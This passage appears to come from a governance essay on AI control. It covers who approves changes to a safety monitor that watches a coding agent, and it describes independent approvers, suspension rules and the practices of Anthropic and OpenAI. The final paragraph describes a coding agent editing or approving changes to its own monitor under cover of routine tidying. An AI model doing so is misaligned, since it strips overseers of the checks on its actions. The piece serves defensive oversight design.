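The approver should be someone accountable for missed attacks, such as the head of security, whose pay and targets don't depend on how fast the agent works. Anthropic's policy has a useful model in its rules for outside reviewers, which bar anyone with a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships there. The company also tries to avoid organisations that depend entirely on it and similar companies for their success. A small company without a security team could ask an outside reviewer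 to approve the plan and any change that suspends trust.

Companies differ in who makes the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but company leadership decides and can do so without the group's involvement. The board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the risk reports. Leaders who want a product released therefore have a large say at both companies. For a monitor, it would be safer if leadership could overrule the independent approver only to refuse a change.

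The approver signs the plan once. Engineers can then make any change on the automatic list themselves, and software records each one. For partial requalification, the approver checks the results before release. Restoring trust after a suspension should take two signatures, in line with OpenAI's rule that more than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure. The approver also decides which list an unclear change belongs on, because the team will prefer the quicker list.

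Anyone on call should be able to suspend the monitor without a signature, and suspension should happen automatically if nobody can explain a warning in time. OpenAI has a similar rule for its most serious monitoring alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

The coding agent shouldn't write or approve changes to its own monitor. This is easy to overlook at a company where the agent writes most of the code, because a request to tidy up the monitor's prompt looks like any other programming task. The company should keep the prompt, the plan and the stored attacks where the agent can't access them.
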